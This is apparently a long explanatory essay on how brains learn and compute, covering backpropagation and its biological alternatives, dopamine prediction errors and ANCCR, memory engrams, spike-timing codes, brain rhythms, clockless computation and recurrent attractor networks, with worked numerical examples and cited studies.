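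Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. This procedure calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, starting at the output and working backwards. Consider a chain with one input x = 1, a weight w₁ = 0.5, a middle unit, a weight w₂ = 2 and an output. The middle unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the output should have been 0, the error is 1. With a learning speed η of 0.1, backpropagation changes the weights by

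Δw₂ = −η × error × (middle unit's activity) = −0.05

Δw₁ = −η × error × w₂ × x = −0.2

The new weights, 0.3 and 1.95, bring the output down to 0.585.

The change in w₁ depends on w₂. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse on a different cell, further along the pathway, and there is no known way for that value to reach the earlier synapse. A separate set of feedback neurons could carry errors backwards, but exact backpropagation would require the feedback synapses to match the forward ones in strength and change in step with them. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists this symmetry, along with long-range communication and global coordination, among the reasons researchers have long thought backpropagation implausible in the cortex. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning methods, adds that the backward pass cannot start until the forward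 pass has finished, and that the network must store the activity of every unit in the meantime. For an input that unfolds over time, it must store the activity for the whole sequence.

Whittington and Dorrell argue that few biological details shape the brain's algorithms, but they make an exception for learning. They accept that learning from locally available signals makes exact backpropagation implausible, though not necessarily an approximation of it.

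The simplest alternative is to broadcast one signal, such as a burst of dopamine after a success, and let every recently active synapse change in response. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that this works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get the same signal. A synapse that helped changes in the same way as one that was merely active at the time, so it takes many repetitions to tell them apart.

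Other proposals give each neuron its own error signal without copying the forward weights. In feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, fixed random weights carry the errors backwards, and the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. Others rely on the shape of pyramidal neurons, which receive much of their sensory input near the cell body and much of their feedback from other areas on distant dendrites. The error could then arise in the dendrites while the cell body continues its ordinary work, without separate forward and backward phases. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes one such algorithm, where the error is the difference between excitation from higher levels and inhibition from neighbouring cells.

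Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, instead assign the errors to dedicated neurons and show that a model with several cortical areas can implement backpropagation this way. In another proposal, a network first settles on a prediction and then receives the actual outcome, and synapses change according to how activity differs between the two moments. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026) describes an early test of whether synapses respond to such differences. The results fit the idea, but the researchers call them only a first step. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and suitability for existing hardware. That is a serious problem for engineers but matters less for neuroscience, because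 the brain's method need not be the one that performs best on computer chips.

The best direct evidence for neuron-specific signals comes from mice. Experimenters normally don't know what each neuron contributes to a behaviour, so Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, decided this themselves. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex and connected them to a striped pattern on a screen. More activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and more activity in the other turned it away. The mice received a reward when the pattern reached the target, and all six improved with practice.

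The researchers measured activity in the dendrites and at the base of the main dendrite, which served as a stand-in for the cell body. They then compared each dendritic signal with what the cell's own activity would predict. Dendritic signals were relatively large while the error was shrinking in the neurons that helped, and while it was growing in the neurons that hindered. A single broadcast signal would have pushed both groups the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the distant dendrites, the difference disappeared and the mice failed to learn properly.

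The signals were faint. A decoder that used them to predict whether a trial would succeed was only 57% accurate, where chance is 50%. Suppressing dendrites could also disrupt learning for other reasons. And the signals followed the error's rate of change, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say they don't know where the signals come from, or whether they instruct synapses to change or are part of the moment-to-moment computation. The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes a purely broadcast system less likely in this part of the cortex, but it doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation.

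### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Neuroscientists know much more about one broadcast signal, dopamine. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques. Most of them fired more when the animal received an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicted the reward, they fired at the cue and not at the reward. If the predicted reward failed to arrive, they fired less. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that this matched the error term in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm from computer science. In those experiments, 55 to 80% of the neurons showed this pattern, according to Dudhabhate and Costa's *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026).

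The algorithm gives each situation s a value V(s), an estimate of the rewards still to come. At each step it calculates an error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then adds αδ to V(s). Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and α is the learning rate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a tone always comes one step before a reward of 1, and α is 0.1. At first the tone has no value, so the error at the reward is 1 and the tone's value rises to 0.1. On the next trial the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. After many trials the value approaches 1 and the error at the reward approaches zero. The tone now causes an error, because it arrives unpredictably and raises the expected reward from 0. With γ = 0.9, that error is 0.9. If the reward doesn't come, the error is −1. These errors match the three responses Schultz saw.

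Causal evidence also comes from an experiment on blocking, an effect Leon Kamin found in the 1960s, in which rats learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the outcome. In prediction-error theories, blocking happens because an expected outcome produces no error to learn from. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) supplied an artificial error by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons with light at the time of the reward, and the rats then learned about the new cue.

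Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a circuit that may compute the error. The nucleus accumbens receives dopamine, and the activity of one type of neuron there resembles V. They stimulated these neurons with seven patterns of light, including steady trains and rising and falling ramps. Dopamine release followed the change in the neurons' activity. It rose quickly at the start, then dipped below its starting level, as the formula predicts when γ is less than 1. From the relative sizes of the rise and the dip, they estimated that a reward one second away counts for 53% of an immediate one. One earlier estimate from mice doing a task was 56%, though another was about 90%. The mice had not learned the patterns, so the subtraction seems to be built into the wiring.

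This is a rare case in neuroscience where the purpose, the algorithm and part of the machinery fit together, though the fit is incomplete. Dopamine can rise gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest theory doesn't allow. Supporters can explain this by changing the theory's assumption about how value grows near the goal. The variety of dopamine neurons is a bigger problem. In one part of the striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports dopamine activity that reinforces repeated actions regardless of reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* describes dopamine's role in learning about events that bring no reward. These results keep the idea of prediction error but extend it well beyond reward.

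Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco wants to replace the theory with a model called ANCCR, in which an animal learns backwards, from rewards to the cues that came before them. Each time a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often a cue precedes a reward, and uses this to work out how likely a reward is to follow the cue. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten is followed by a reward, the backward association is 100% and the forward one is 10%. In this model, dopamine controls whether, and how much, the animal learns from an event.

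Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, from the same laboratory, gave thirsty mice a tone followed by sugar water. Mice with about a minute between trials needed 94 trials to learn, and mice with ten minutes needed only 9, so both groups took about an hour and a half. The total time needed to learn stayed about the same for intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes, but not for an interval of an hour. Mice that received only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned no faster than the other one-minute group, so having few trials per day does not explain the result. When only half the tones brought a reward, mice needed 45 rewards instead of 94. During training, the dip in dopamine after a missing reward appeared long after the dopamine response to the tone, though in the standard theory the two should develop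 together.

ANCCR predicts the effect of the interval because it learns from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. Burke and colleagues found that the temporal-difference models they tested did not reproduce the effect. They acknowledge that one could add an interval-dependent learning rate to such a model, but consider this ad hoc.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) defends temporal-difference learning against ANCCR. In its experiments, extra rewards without a cue weakened mice's licking and dopamine responses to the original cue, but extra rewards with their own cue did not. The researchers argue that these results contradict ANCCR, and that temporal-difference models explain them if the models represent the time between trials appropriately.

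Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), also from Namboodiri's laboratory, replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* with a new prediction from the backward account, that each reward without a given cue before it erodes the memory that the cue precedes rewards. They taught mice that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time, then stopped rewarding A until the mice ignored it. Mice that had meanwhile received no rewards relearned A within a few trials. Mice that had kept receiving rewards after B relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine neurons during those rewards protected the memory. The memory also eroded when the rewards after B began only once the unrewarded A sessions were over, which rival models based on prediction error did not predict.

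Temporal-difference learning is hard to refute because its predictions depend on how the modeller divides time into situations, and a better division can often rescue a failed model. ANCCR makes sharper predictions, but much of the evidence for it comes from the laboratory that invented it. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it. They also think the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, and any successor will have to explain it.

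### Where memories are stored

Researchers call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In 2012, Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT genetically modified mice so that hippocampal neurons active during a frightening experience became sensitive to light. The mice received foot shocks in one box. Later, in a different box where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear when the researchers shone light on those neurons. Reactivating a small set of cells was therefore enough to bring back a learned fear.

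This experiment doesn't show what had changed in the cells. In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks protein production, straight after the shocks. The next day the mice did not freeze when they returned to the box, and their engram cells lacked the strengthened synapses found in untreated mice. Yet shining light on those cells still made the mice freeze. Ryan and colleagues suggested that the memory lies in which cells connect to which, and that ordinary cues need stronger synapses to retrieve it. The pattern of connections is still a property of synapses, so the network could store the memory, but the strengthening they measured can't hold all of it.

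The psychologist Charles Gallistel rejects the idea that synapses store memories. He argues that animals remember quantities, such as how long food takes to arrive or how far away the nest is, and use them in calculations. In his view, the brain couldn't recover any one of those quantities from a synapse whose strength reflects many different experiences. He proposes that neurons instead store numbers in molecules inside the cell, possibly RNA, much as DNA stores genetic information.

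A 2014 experiment by Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues offers some support. They trained single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating the incoming fibres directly. The cells learned to pause their firing after a delay that matched the training interval, although the stimulation contained no changing pattern from which a network could have worked out the time. The timing therefore seems to arise within the cell. But the intervals lasted a fraction of a second, and the experiment did not identify a molecule that encodes a number. The kind of store Gallistel imagines would also need machinery to turn spikes into molecular code and back, which nobody has demonstrated.

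In principle, a large group of synapses can preserve a memory together even if no single synapse does, which would answer Gallistel's complaint about mixed-up synapses. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* describes a network whose synapses can only be strong or weak. The network stores a pattern after one presentation and retrieves it from its content, even though each synapse takes part in many memories. It is less clear whether animals can store precise durations this way and do arithmetic with them.

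Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, including Gallistel, also challenge synaptic theories in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024). They argue that theories in which pairing a cue with a reward strengthens the synapses between active neurons fail to predict how fast animals learn, and that the amount of information the cue gives about the reward's timing predicts it better. Burke and colleagues' result when only half the tones were rewarded conflicts with earlier information-based theories, which predict no change in the number of rewards an animal needs to learn. In any case, this evidence concerns what animals learn from, and a network of synapses could learn from either pairings or information about timing.

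Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, which gives the human brain a capacity of 59 to 590 terabytes. That capacity doesn't show that synapses store memories. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* provides more direct support. Larger synapses are usually stronger, so the size difference is what one would expect if strengthening creates or maintains a place cell's response. However, this is a correlation, and the cells may differ in other ways. Neurons also change how easily they fire by adjusting the number and location of their ion channels. A record of synaptic strengths alone would miss those changes and any part of a memory that depends on them.

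## Spike timing, rhythms and the absence of a central clock

Even a complete list of synaptic strengths and ion channels would leave out when each spike arrives. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much this timing matters. Supporters of rate coding think a neuron conveys information through the number of spikes it fires over some period and that their exact timing is mostly noise, while supporters of timing codes think the timing carries information that is lost when spikes are only counted.

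A neuron can certainly be sensitive to timing. Take an integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple model that adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks away. Suppose each of two inputs raises the voltage by 6 mV, the rise decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds (ms), and the neuron fires if the voltage gets 10 mV above rest. If the second input arrives Δt milliseconds after the first, the voltage peaks at

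6e^(−Δt/5) + 6

When the inputs arrive 1 ms apart, 4.9 mV of the first remains, the total is 10.9 mV, and the neuron fires. When they arrive 10 ms apart, only 0.8 mV remains, the total is 6.8 mV, and the neuron does not fire, even though it again received two spikes. A neuron like this is a coincidence detector because it fires only if the gap is shorter than about 2 ms. With a time constant of 50 ms, it would fire for gaps of up to 20 ms and come much closer to counting spikes.

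### What counts as a rate

Part of the dispute is about how long to count spikes for. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) distinguishes the period of activity that contains all of a neuron's information about a stimulus from the timing precision needed to extract it. If counting all the spikes in the period together loses no information, the neuron is using a rate code. If finer timing adds information, the code is temporal. For example, neurons in the touch area of a rat's cortex take 30 to 40 ms to indicate which whisker moved, but getting all the information requires timing their spikes to about 5 ms. Each neuron usually fires at most one spike in that period, so the information is mainly in the timing of the first spike.

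Rate codes also have a problem with speed. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that neurons in the human brain fire 0.7 spikes per second on average, or one every 1.4 seconds. A single neuron firing this rarely cannot signal a rate within a few tens of milliseconds. The usual answer is that the receiving cell averages over many neurons. A hundred neurons firing ten times a second produce about 50 spikes in 50 ms, which is enough to estimate a rate.

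An influential model by Michael Shadlen and William Newsome supported this view. In it, a neuron's voltage wanders randomly up to the threshold, so any pattern in the timing of the inputs is lost. The model assumes the inputs are unrelated to one another, but according to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, recordings from living animals show long quiet periods interrupted by large, brief jumps in voltage, as one would expect if many inputs arrived together.

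The mechanism that generates spikes is precise enough for a timing code. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into a cortical neuron. A constant current produced spikes at different times on each repetition, but a rapidly fluctuating one, similar to what a neuron receives in a living brain, produced spikes whose timing was repeatable to about a millisecond. Some of the apparent noise in behaving animals may come from behaviour that the experimenters didn't track. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, tracked mice's whiskers closely and found that over 70% of the spikes in layer 4 of the touch cortex came in windows of a few milliseconds after a whisker touched something.

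### Where timing matters and where rates suffice

Hearing provides the clearest evidence that spike timing matters. In people, a sound from the left reaches the left ear up to about 0.7 ms before the right, and listeners use such differences to locate sounds. Fibres in the auditory nerve preserve this timing by phase locking, meaning they tend to fire at a particular point in the sound wave's cycle. Many animals have circuits that compare the timing of spikes from the two ears. These circuits need faster cells than the neuron in the example, which would respond the same way to a 0.7 ms gap as to no gap.

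Blurring the spike times in a living auditory nerve is impractical, so Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, did it in a simulation. They simulated 32,000 nerve fibres per ear and trained artificial networks to locate sounds and recognise voices and words from the spikes. They then lowered the highest frequency at which the fibres could phase lock from 3,000 to 50 cycles per second (Hz), retraining the networks each time. This blurred the spike times but barely changed the average firing rates across the fibres. The networks' average error in locating a sound rose by 6.4 degrees, and their accuracy fell by 10.5% for voices but only 2.1% for words. Networks with phase locking up to 1,000 Hz located sounds most like humans do. The researchers had not fitted the networks to human data, which makes the resemblance more convincing, but it is still indirect evidence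 about brains.

Eye movements provide good evidence that neurons can signal through their firing rate. *Cerebellar Purkinje cells control eye movements with a rapid rate code* (Payne, French and colleagues, 2019) examines Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex, in a region two synapses away from the neurons that drive the eye muscles. In 120 cells from monkeys and 33 from mice, the firing rate closely followed the speed of the animal's gaze. The regularity of the spikes also changed with gaze speed, so averages could not show whether rate or regularity mattered. In small moment-to-moment fluctuations, one extra spike within 50 ms went with a change in eye speed of about 0.1 degrees per second, while regularity had no predictive value.

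The researchers then used mice whose Purkinje cells responded to light, and delivered the same number of light pulses in half a second, either evenly or irregularly spaced. The resulting eye movements depended on the firing rate, and the researchers found no additional effect of irregularity. But the rate had to be measured with a precision of 3 to 5 ms to predict the movements, which is as fine as some timing codes. The experiment also tested only the pattern of spikes within each cell, not whether it matters that different Purkinje cells fire together.

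In most of the cortex the evidence is less clear. According to Panzeri and colleagues, extracting all the information requires a precision of 2 to 5 ms in the first cortical area for touch, 5 to 10 ms for hearing, 10 to 100 ms for vision and over 100 ms for taste. These figures describe what an experimenter can learn from a recording. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, argues that the useful question is instead whether rates or spike times have a causal role in the brain's activity.

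One series of experiments showed that a brain can use fine timing. Researchers stimulated two nearby points in rats' cortex and trained the rats to distinguish simultaneous pulses from slightly staggered ones. The rats could detect a gap of 1 ms in the touch cortex, 3 ms in the auditory cortex and 15 ms in the visual cortex. It is harder to show that animals rely on this ability in ordinary perception. In one study, animals judged textures more accurately on trials when the millisecond timing of their neurons' spikes correctly indicated the texture. Spike counts over tens of milliseconds were much less closely related to success. In contrast, another study of the touch cortex found that coarse firing rates matched the animals' performance better than precise spike times did. Panzeri and colleagues conclude that precise timing is an important part of the neural code, but admit that most of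 the evidence is observational. A causal test would have to shift individual spikes in time without changing their number, which is very difficult because neighbouring neurons often respond at different times.

The brain may also convert one kind of code into the other. Neurons in the sense organs and the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex, usually carry information at finer timescales than cortical neurons do. *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning* argues that the auditory cortex turns differences in the timing of a sound into differences in which neurons fire. The paper's model learns only from firing rates and needs this conversion to learn quickly. This would explain why animals need their auditory cortex to learn to distinguish sounds that change over time, but don't need it to learn to distinguish pure tones.

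### How rhythms arise

When the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, an electrode in the surrounding tissue picks up a rhythm. Two of the most studied rhythms are theta, at roughly 4 to 12 Hz, and gamma, at roughly 30 to 100 Hz.

Gamma rhythms can arise within a small patch of tissue. Excitatory neurons fire and activate nearby inhibitory neurons, which then silence them. As the inhibition wears off, the excitatory neurons fire again, so the rhythm doesn't need an external clock. If one round takes 20 ms, the rhythm is 50 Hz. *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* reports experiments on cats whose excitatory neurons in the visual cortex were made sensitive to light. Steady light produced a strong gamma rhythm in these neurons, and stronger light made it faster.

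The theta rhythm in a rat's hippocampus involves more of the brain. It arises from local inhibitory neurons together with input from the medial septum, a region near the middle of the brain, according to *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*. Slow rhythms tend to involve large networks because signals take longer to travel around them.

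Rhythms provide another possible timing code, in which a spike's meaning depends on when in the cycle it occurs. The best-known example is phase precession, which John O'Keefe and Michael Recce discovered in the place cells of rats. A place cell fires late in the theta cycle when the rat enters the cell's place field, then earlier in each successive cycle as the rat crosses the field.

*Hippocampal phase precession may be generated by chimera dynamics* gives typical frequencies of 8 Hz for theta and 9 Hz for the place cell. A theta cycle then lasts 125 ms, but the cell fires a burst of spikes every 111 ms, so each burst comes 14 ms, or 40 degrees, earlier in the cycle than the last. After four or five cycles the shift adds up to 180 degrees, which *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* gives as the typical range for a single crossing of the cell's field. The cell fires at a similar rate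 as the rat enters and leaves the field, but at different phases, so the phase can indicate how far across the rat is. Place cells with neighbouring fields can also fire one after another within a single theta cycle, in the order in which the rat passes through the fields.

Phase seems to carry information in people too, though not in the way theorists expected. John Lisman and colleagues proposed that the brain holds a list of items in memory by making the neurons for successive items fire at successive phases of theta. *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* (Liebe, Niediek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with recordings from 1,420 neurons in 16 patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients saw four pictures in a row and had to remember their order for about two and a half seconds. During that wait, the neurons' firing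 rates carried no information about a picture's place in the sequence. Their phases did, but the order of the phases did not match the order of the pictures. The phases carried this information only on trials that the patient answered correctly.

However, the order of the phases did not match the order of the pictures. *Theta-phase dependent neuronal coding during sequence learning in human single neurons* had reported such a match, but its participants learned one fixed sequence, whereas Liebe and colleagues used new sequences throughout. They also trained artificial recurrent networks on a similar task. The networks developed theta rhythms and phase-dependent firing that were not built in, and their phases did not follow the order of the items either. In both the patients and the networks, phase order seemed to depend on the interval between items and the frequency of the rhythm.

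### Do rhythms do any work?

In some theories, rhythms help the brain process information. According to one, neurons that respond to the same object fire in synchrony, which would let the brain group the object's colour, shape and movement together. According to another, called communication through coherence, two brain areas exchange signals effectively when their rhythms are aligned, so the brain could direct attention by adjusting the alignment.

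Besosa, Qin and colleagues argue in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026) that rhythms are largely a consequence of how circuits are built. A gamma rhythm's frequency and strength depend on how strong the circuit's input is and how quickly inhibition responds, so in their view the rhythm cannot also be a separate channel for routing messages. They point out that gamma changes with the contrast and size of the image in macaque visual cortex, seems weaker and less consistent in humans than in cats and some other primates, and is often weak or absent when awake animals see natural scenes. Much of the older evidence for synchrony came from anaesthetised animals looking at striped patterns.

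*Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex* (Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that the phase of gamma matters. Two macaques watched a shape slowly change into other shapes and had to release a lever when the original reappeared. During the task, a single weak electrical pulse to V2, an early visual area, sent a burst of spikes to another area, V4. The researchers then worked out the phase of V4's gamma cycle when the burst arrived.

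Neurons in V4 responded to the burst only during about a quarter of the gamma cycle. In sessions where the pulses made the monkeys miss more often, they missed the shape on 31.9% of trials when the burst arrived at the most effective phase of that cycle, 15% when it arrived at the least effective phase, and 12.5% without a pulse. At the most effective phase, the pulses also delayed responses by 45 ms in one monkey and 70 ms in the other.

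This is strong evidence that the effect of a spike depends on when it arrives in the cycle, but weaker evidence that the brain adjusts the cycle to select what to attend to, because the researchers supplied the extra spikes themselves and did not change the rhythm. Besosa and colleagues could accept the result, because if inhibition rises and falls with the rhythm, a spike that arrives when inhibition is low will have more effect, whether or not the rhythm evolved for that purpose. The cat experiments have a similar implication. When the researchers drove neurons with randomly varying light, the circuit passed on the parts of the input that matched its own gamma rhythm better than the rest.

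Experiments on whether memory depends on theta have had mixed results. In *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state*, five rats had to alternate between two choices, waiting 10 or 30 seconds between choices. They spent some of the waits running on a treadmill, which kept theta going, and others resting, when theta was less persistent. They chose correctly 85 to 93% of the time, with no significant difference between conditions, so this kind of memory does not require a continuous theta rhythm during the wait. But *Hippocampal Place Cell Sequences Are Impaired in a Rat Model* cites experiments in which reducing phase precession, or disrupting the precise order of firing within theta cycles, made animals' spatial memory worse. Phase precession can also be impaired without disrupting the order of firing. *Distinct roles of dentate gyrus and medial entorhinal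 cortex inputs* reports this in one part of the hippocampus after damage to the entorhinal cortex.

Interventions like these can also create conditions that a healthy brain rarely produces. In *Seizure-Inducible Risks of In Vivo Optogenetic Manipulations*, a single session of light stimulation in the hippocampus or nearby areas was enough to cause seizure-like activity in mice, at light levels no higher than researchers commonly use. Using light to disturb a rhythm may therefore disturb much other brain activity too.

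### Brains without a clock

No single rhythm sets when every neuron in the brain updates. A small cluster of cells keeps approximate daily time, and theta and gamma rhythms can organise activity in particular regions, but György Buzsáki, a leading researcher on brain rhythms, has noted that nobody found the central clock that older theories of timing assumed. Artificial networks usually update layer by layer, on a clock, and some people conclude that brains and artificial networks must compute in fundamentally different ways. *NeuronSoup* (2026), for instance, starts from the observation that the cortex has no global clock, and describes a classifier without layers or synchronised updates.

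We can test this argument with the two-input neuron from the start of this section. Suppose a program updates the neuron once every 20 ms, adding up the inputs that have arrived since the last update. Whether the inputs arrive 1 ms or 10 ms apart, the program adds 6 and 6, gets 12 mV, and makes the neuron fire. The neuron should not fire when the inputs are 10 ms apart, but the program gets this wrong because it discards their timing.

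If the program instead updates every 0.1 ms and lets the voltage decay a little at each step, it gets 10.9 mV for the 1 ms gap and 6.8 mV for the 10 ms gap, and gives the right answer for both. The program still runs on a clock, so the first version failed because its steps were too long compared with the neuron's 5 ms time constant.

Steps of any fixed size still cause some errors. If the inputs arrive 2.4 ms apart, the voltage peaks at 9.7 mV and the neuron stays silent. A program that rounds arrival times to the nearest millisecond treats the gap as 2 ms, calculates a peak of 10.02 mV, and makes the neuron fire. *EvtSNN* reports similar errors in simulated networks. Steps of 0.01 ms gave almost the same voltages as a method without fixed steps, but steps of 1 ms changed which neurons fired and when. An event-driven program instead calculates when the next spike will arrive and jumps straight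 to it. It has no fixed steps to cause these errors, although it may run on a processor whose clock ticks billions of times a second. In Marr's terms, the processor's clock belongs to the implementation and needn't appear in the algorithm.

A system without a central clock can do the same work as one that has it. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) describes a network whose units update in any order, each with a local timer that stops it from getting more than one step ahead of its neighbours. The network exactly reproduced the results of the synchronised version. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) demonstrates hardware without a clock, using artificial neurons that spike at any moment on a commercially available type of chip. Brains are therefore not unique in lacking a clock, and the lack of one is not enough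 to explain what they can do.

A more serious difference is that a neuron's voltage varies continuously, while a digital computer stores numbers with limited precision. Tiny differences grow in a chaotic system, so a digital simulation of a chaotic brain would eventually depart from the original. But the original would not repeat itself either. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated a piece of rat cortex and found that the random release of transmitter at synapses made its activity diverge rapidly, though input from the thalamus could briefly overcome this and produce reliable spike times. If noise makes a brain's exact path unrepeatable, a simulation can fairly aim for the same typical behaviour instead. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) points out that digital systems can preserve a chaotic system's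 long-run statistics.

Continuous processes might have some feature that no digital computer can approximate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions a result by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate. Whether any brain uses such a process is unknown. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises a less exotic argument by the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who hold that the brain's continuous processes, such as ion flows and electric fields, affect its spikes so closely that a model cannot leave them out without losing part of the computation. This could well be true of many present models, but the claim is about which details matter, and experiments can test those one at a time. It doesn't show that a simulation with fine time steps would fail if it included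 the details.

A simulation also need not run in real time. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano stresses that pausing a digital computation does not affect its result, whereas the brain's activity unfolds in real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025). A program that takes an hour to simulate one second of a tennis player's brain can still produce the right spikes, but it would be too slow to return a serve.

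The clearest remaining difference is that most artificial networks have no time axis, and their connections have weights but no delays. Saddler and McDermott's networks used precise timing although they updated layer by layer, because their input listed the spikes in each short slice of time. In the cortex, a spike can take from 1 to 100 ms to travel along an axon, according to *NeuronSoup*. Suppose the two neurons that supply the 6 mV inputs fire at the same moment. If their spikes take 3 and 4 ms to arrive, the receiving neuron fires. If one axon is longer and its spike takes 13 ms, the receiving neuron stays silent. The weights are the same in both cases, so on the sufficiency reading the neuron should have done the same thing both times.

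## Feedback loops and the dynamics of neural populations

Unlike the two-input neuron in the previous section, most neurons in the cortex affect their own later input, because their spikes reach cells that connect back to them, directly or through other cells. A network with such loops can stay active after its input has stopped, and so hold information for much longer than any single cell could.

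### The recurrent equation

The usual description of a recurrent network is

τ dr/dt = −r + W f(r) + I

Here r lists how strongly each neuron is being driven, and f turns each of these numbers into a firing rate. W is the table of synaptic weights, so W f(r) gives each neuron the sum of the firing rates of the neurons that connect to it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. I is the input from outside the network. The term −r is a leak, which on its own would return r to zero with time constant τ. Each neuron's drive therefore moves towards its total input from the network and from outside, at a speed set by τ.

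If a program solves this equation in time steps of length τ, the old value of r cancels out and the new value is W f(r) + I, which is the discrete-time update used in an artificial recurrent network.

The smallest case is one unit that excites itself with weight w. If f leaves its input unchanged, the equation becomes

τ dr/dt = −(1 − w) r + I

When the input stops, the activity fades with time constant τ/(1 − w). If τ is 20 milliseconds (ms) and there is no self-excitation (w = 0), the time constant is 20 ms. With w = 0.9, the loop replaces nine tenths of what leaks away, and the activity lasts ten times as long, 200 ms. With w = 0.99, it lasts 2 seconds. At exactly w = 1, the loop cancels the leak and the activity doesn't fade at all. The unit is then what engineers call an integrator, because it adds up its input over time. An input of 1 that lasts 100 ms raises r by 5, and r stays at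 that level after the input ends.

Brains need integrators, which add up a signal over time. For example, the command that moves the eyes is a brief burst that specifies a speed, but the muscles then need a steady signal to hold the eyes in their new position. In goldfish, persistent neural activity converts the burst into the steady signal.

The strength of the loop has to be set precisely, because holding a value with a time constant of 20 seconds requires w = 0.999. If w falls to 0.99, the value is mostly gone after a few seconds, and if it rises to 1.01, the activity doubles every 1.4 seconds. In the earlier example of spike-timing plasticity, one pairing of spikes strengthened a synapse by 0.61%. That would be enough to raise w from 0.999 to 1.005, and the activity would then keep growing. Slower synapses help somewhat. If the current in the loop lasts 100 ms, as currents through NMDA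 receptors can, w = 0.995 gives the same 20-second time constant.

Another solution is to keep correcting the error. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* notes that when an animal's body grows, or it switches from walking to swimming, a given self-motion signal should count for a different amount. It cites recordings from hippocampal place cells in which a lasting conflict between self-motion and visual cues changed the integrator's gain, which is how far the internal estimate moves for each unit of movement.

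### Attractors

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a network's activity settles into and stays in. The integrator with w = 1 has a continuous set of them, since any level of activity will persist. This makes it fragile, because the slightest error in w leaves only one resting level, or none.

A memory for a few alternatives is much sturdier. Suppose the unit's output f is 1 when r is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and w = 1. Without input, r settles at either 0 or 1, and a short push past 0.5 moves it from 0 to 1, where it stays. If w drifts down to 0.9, the upper state moves to 0.9 and the memory of the push survives. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a network can have many attractors of this kind, each storing a pattern, and that a network started with part of a pattern can settle into the whole pattern.

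### The fly's compass

The best-understood recurrent circuit in any brain tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. The theory behind it came from research on rats. In 1984 James Ranck described neurons in the rat brain that fire only when the animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever it is in the room. These head-direction cells keep their preferred directions in darkness, though the directions slowly drift. When one cell's preferred direction shifts, the others shift by the same amount.

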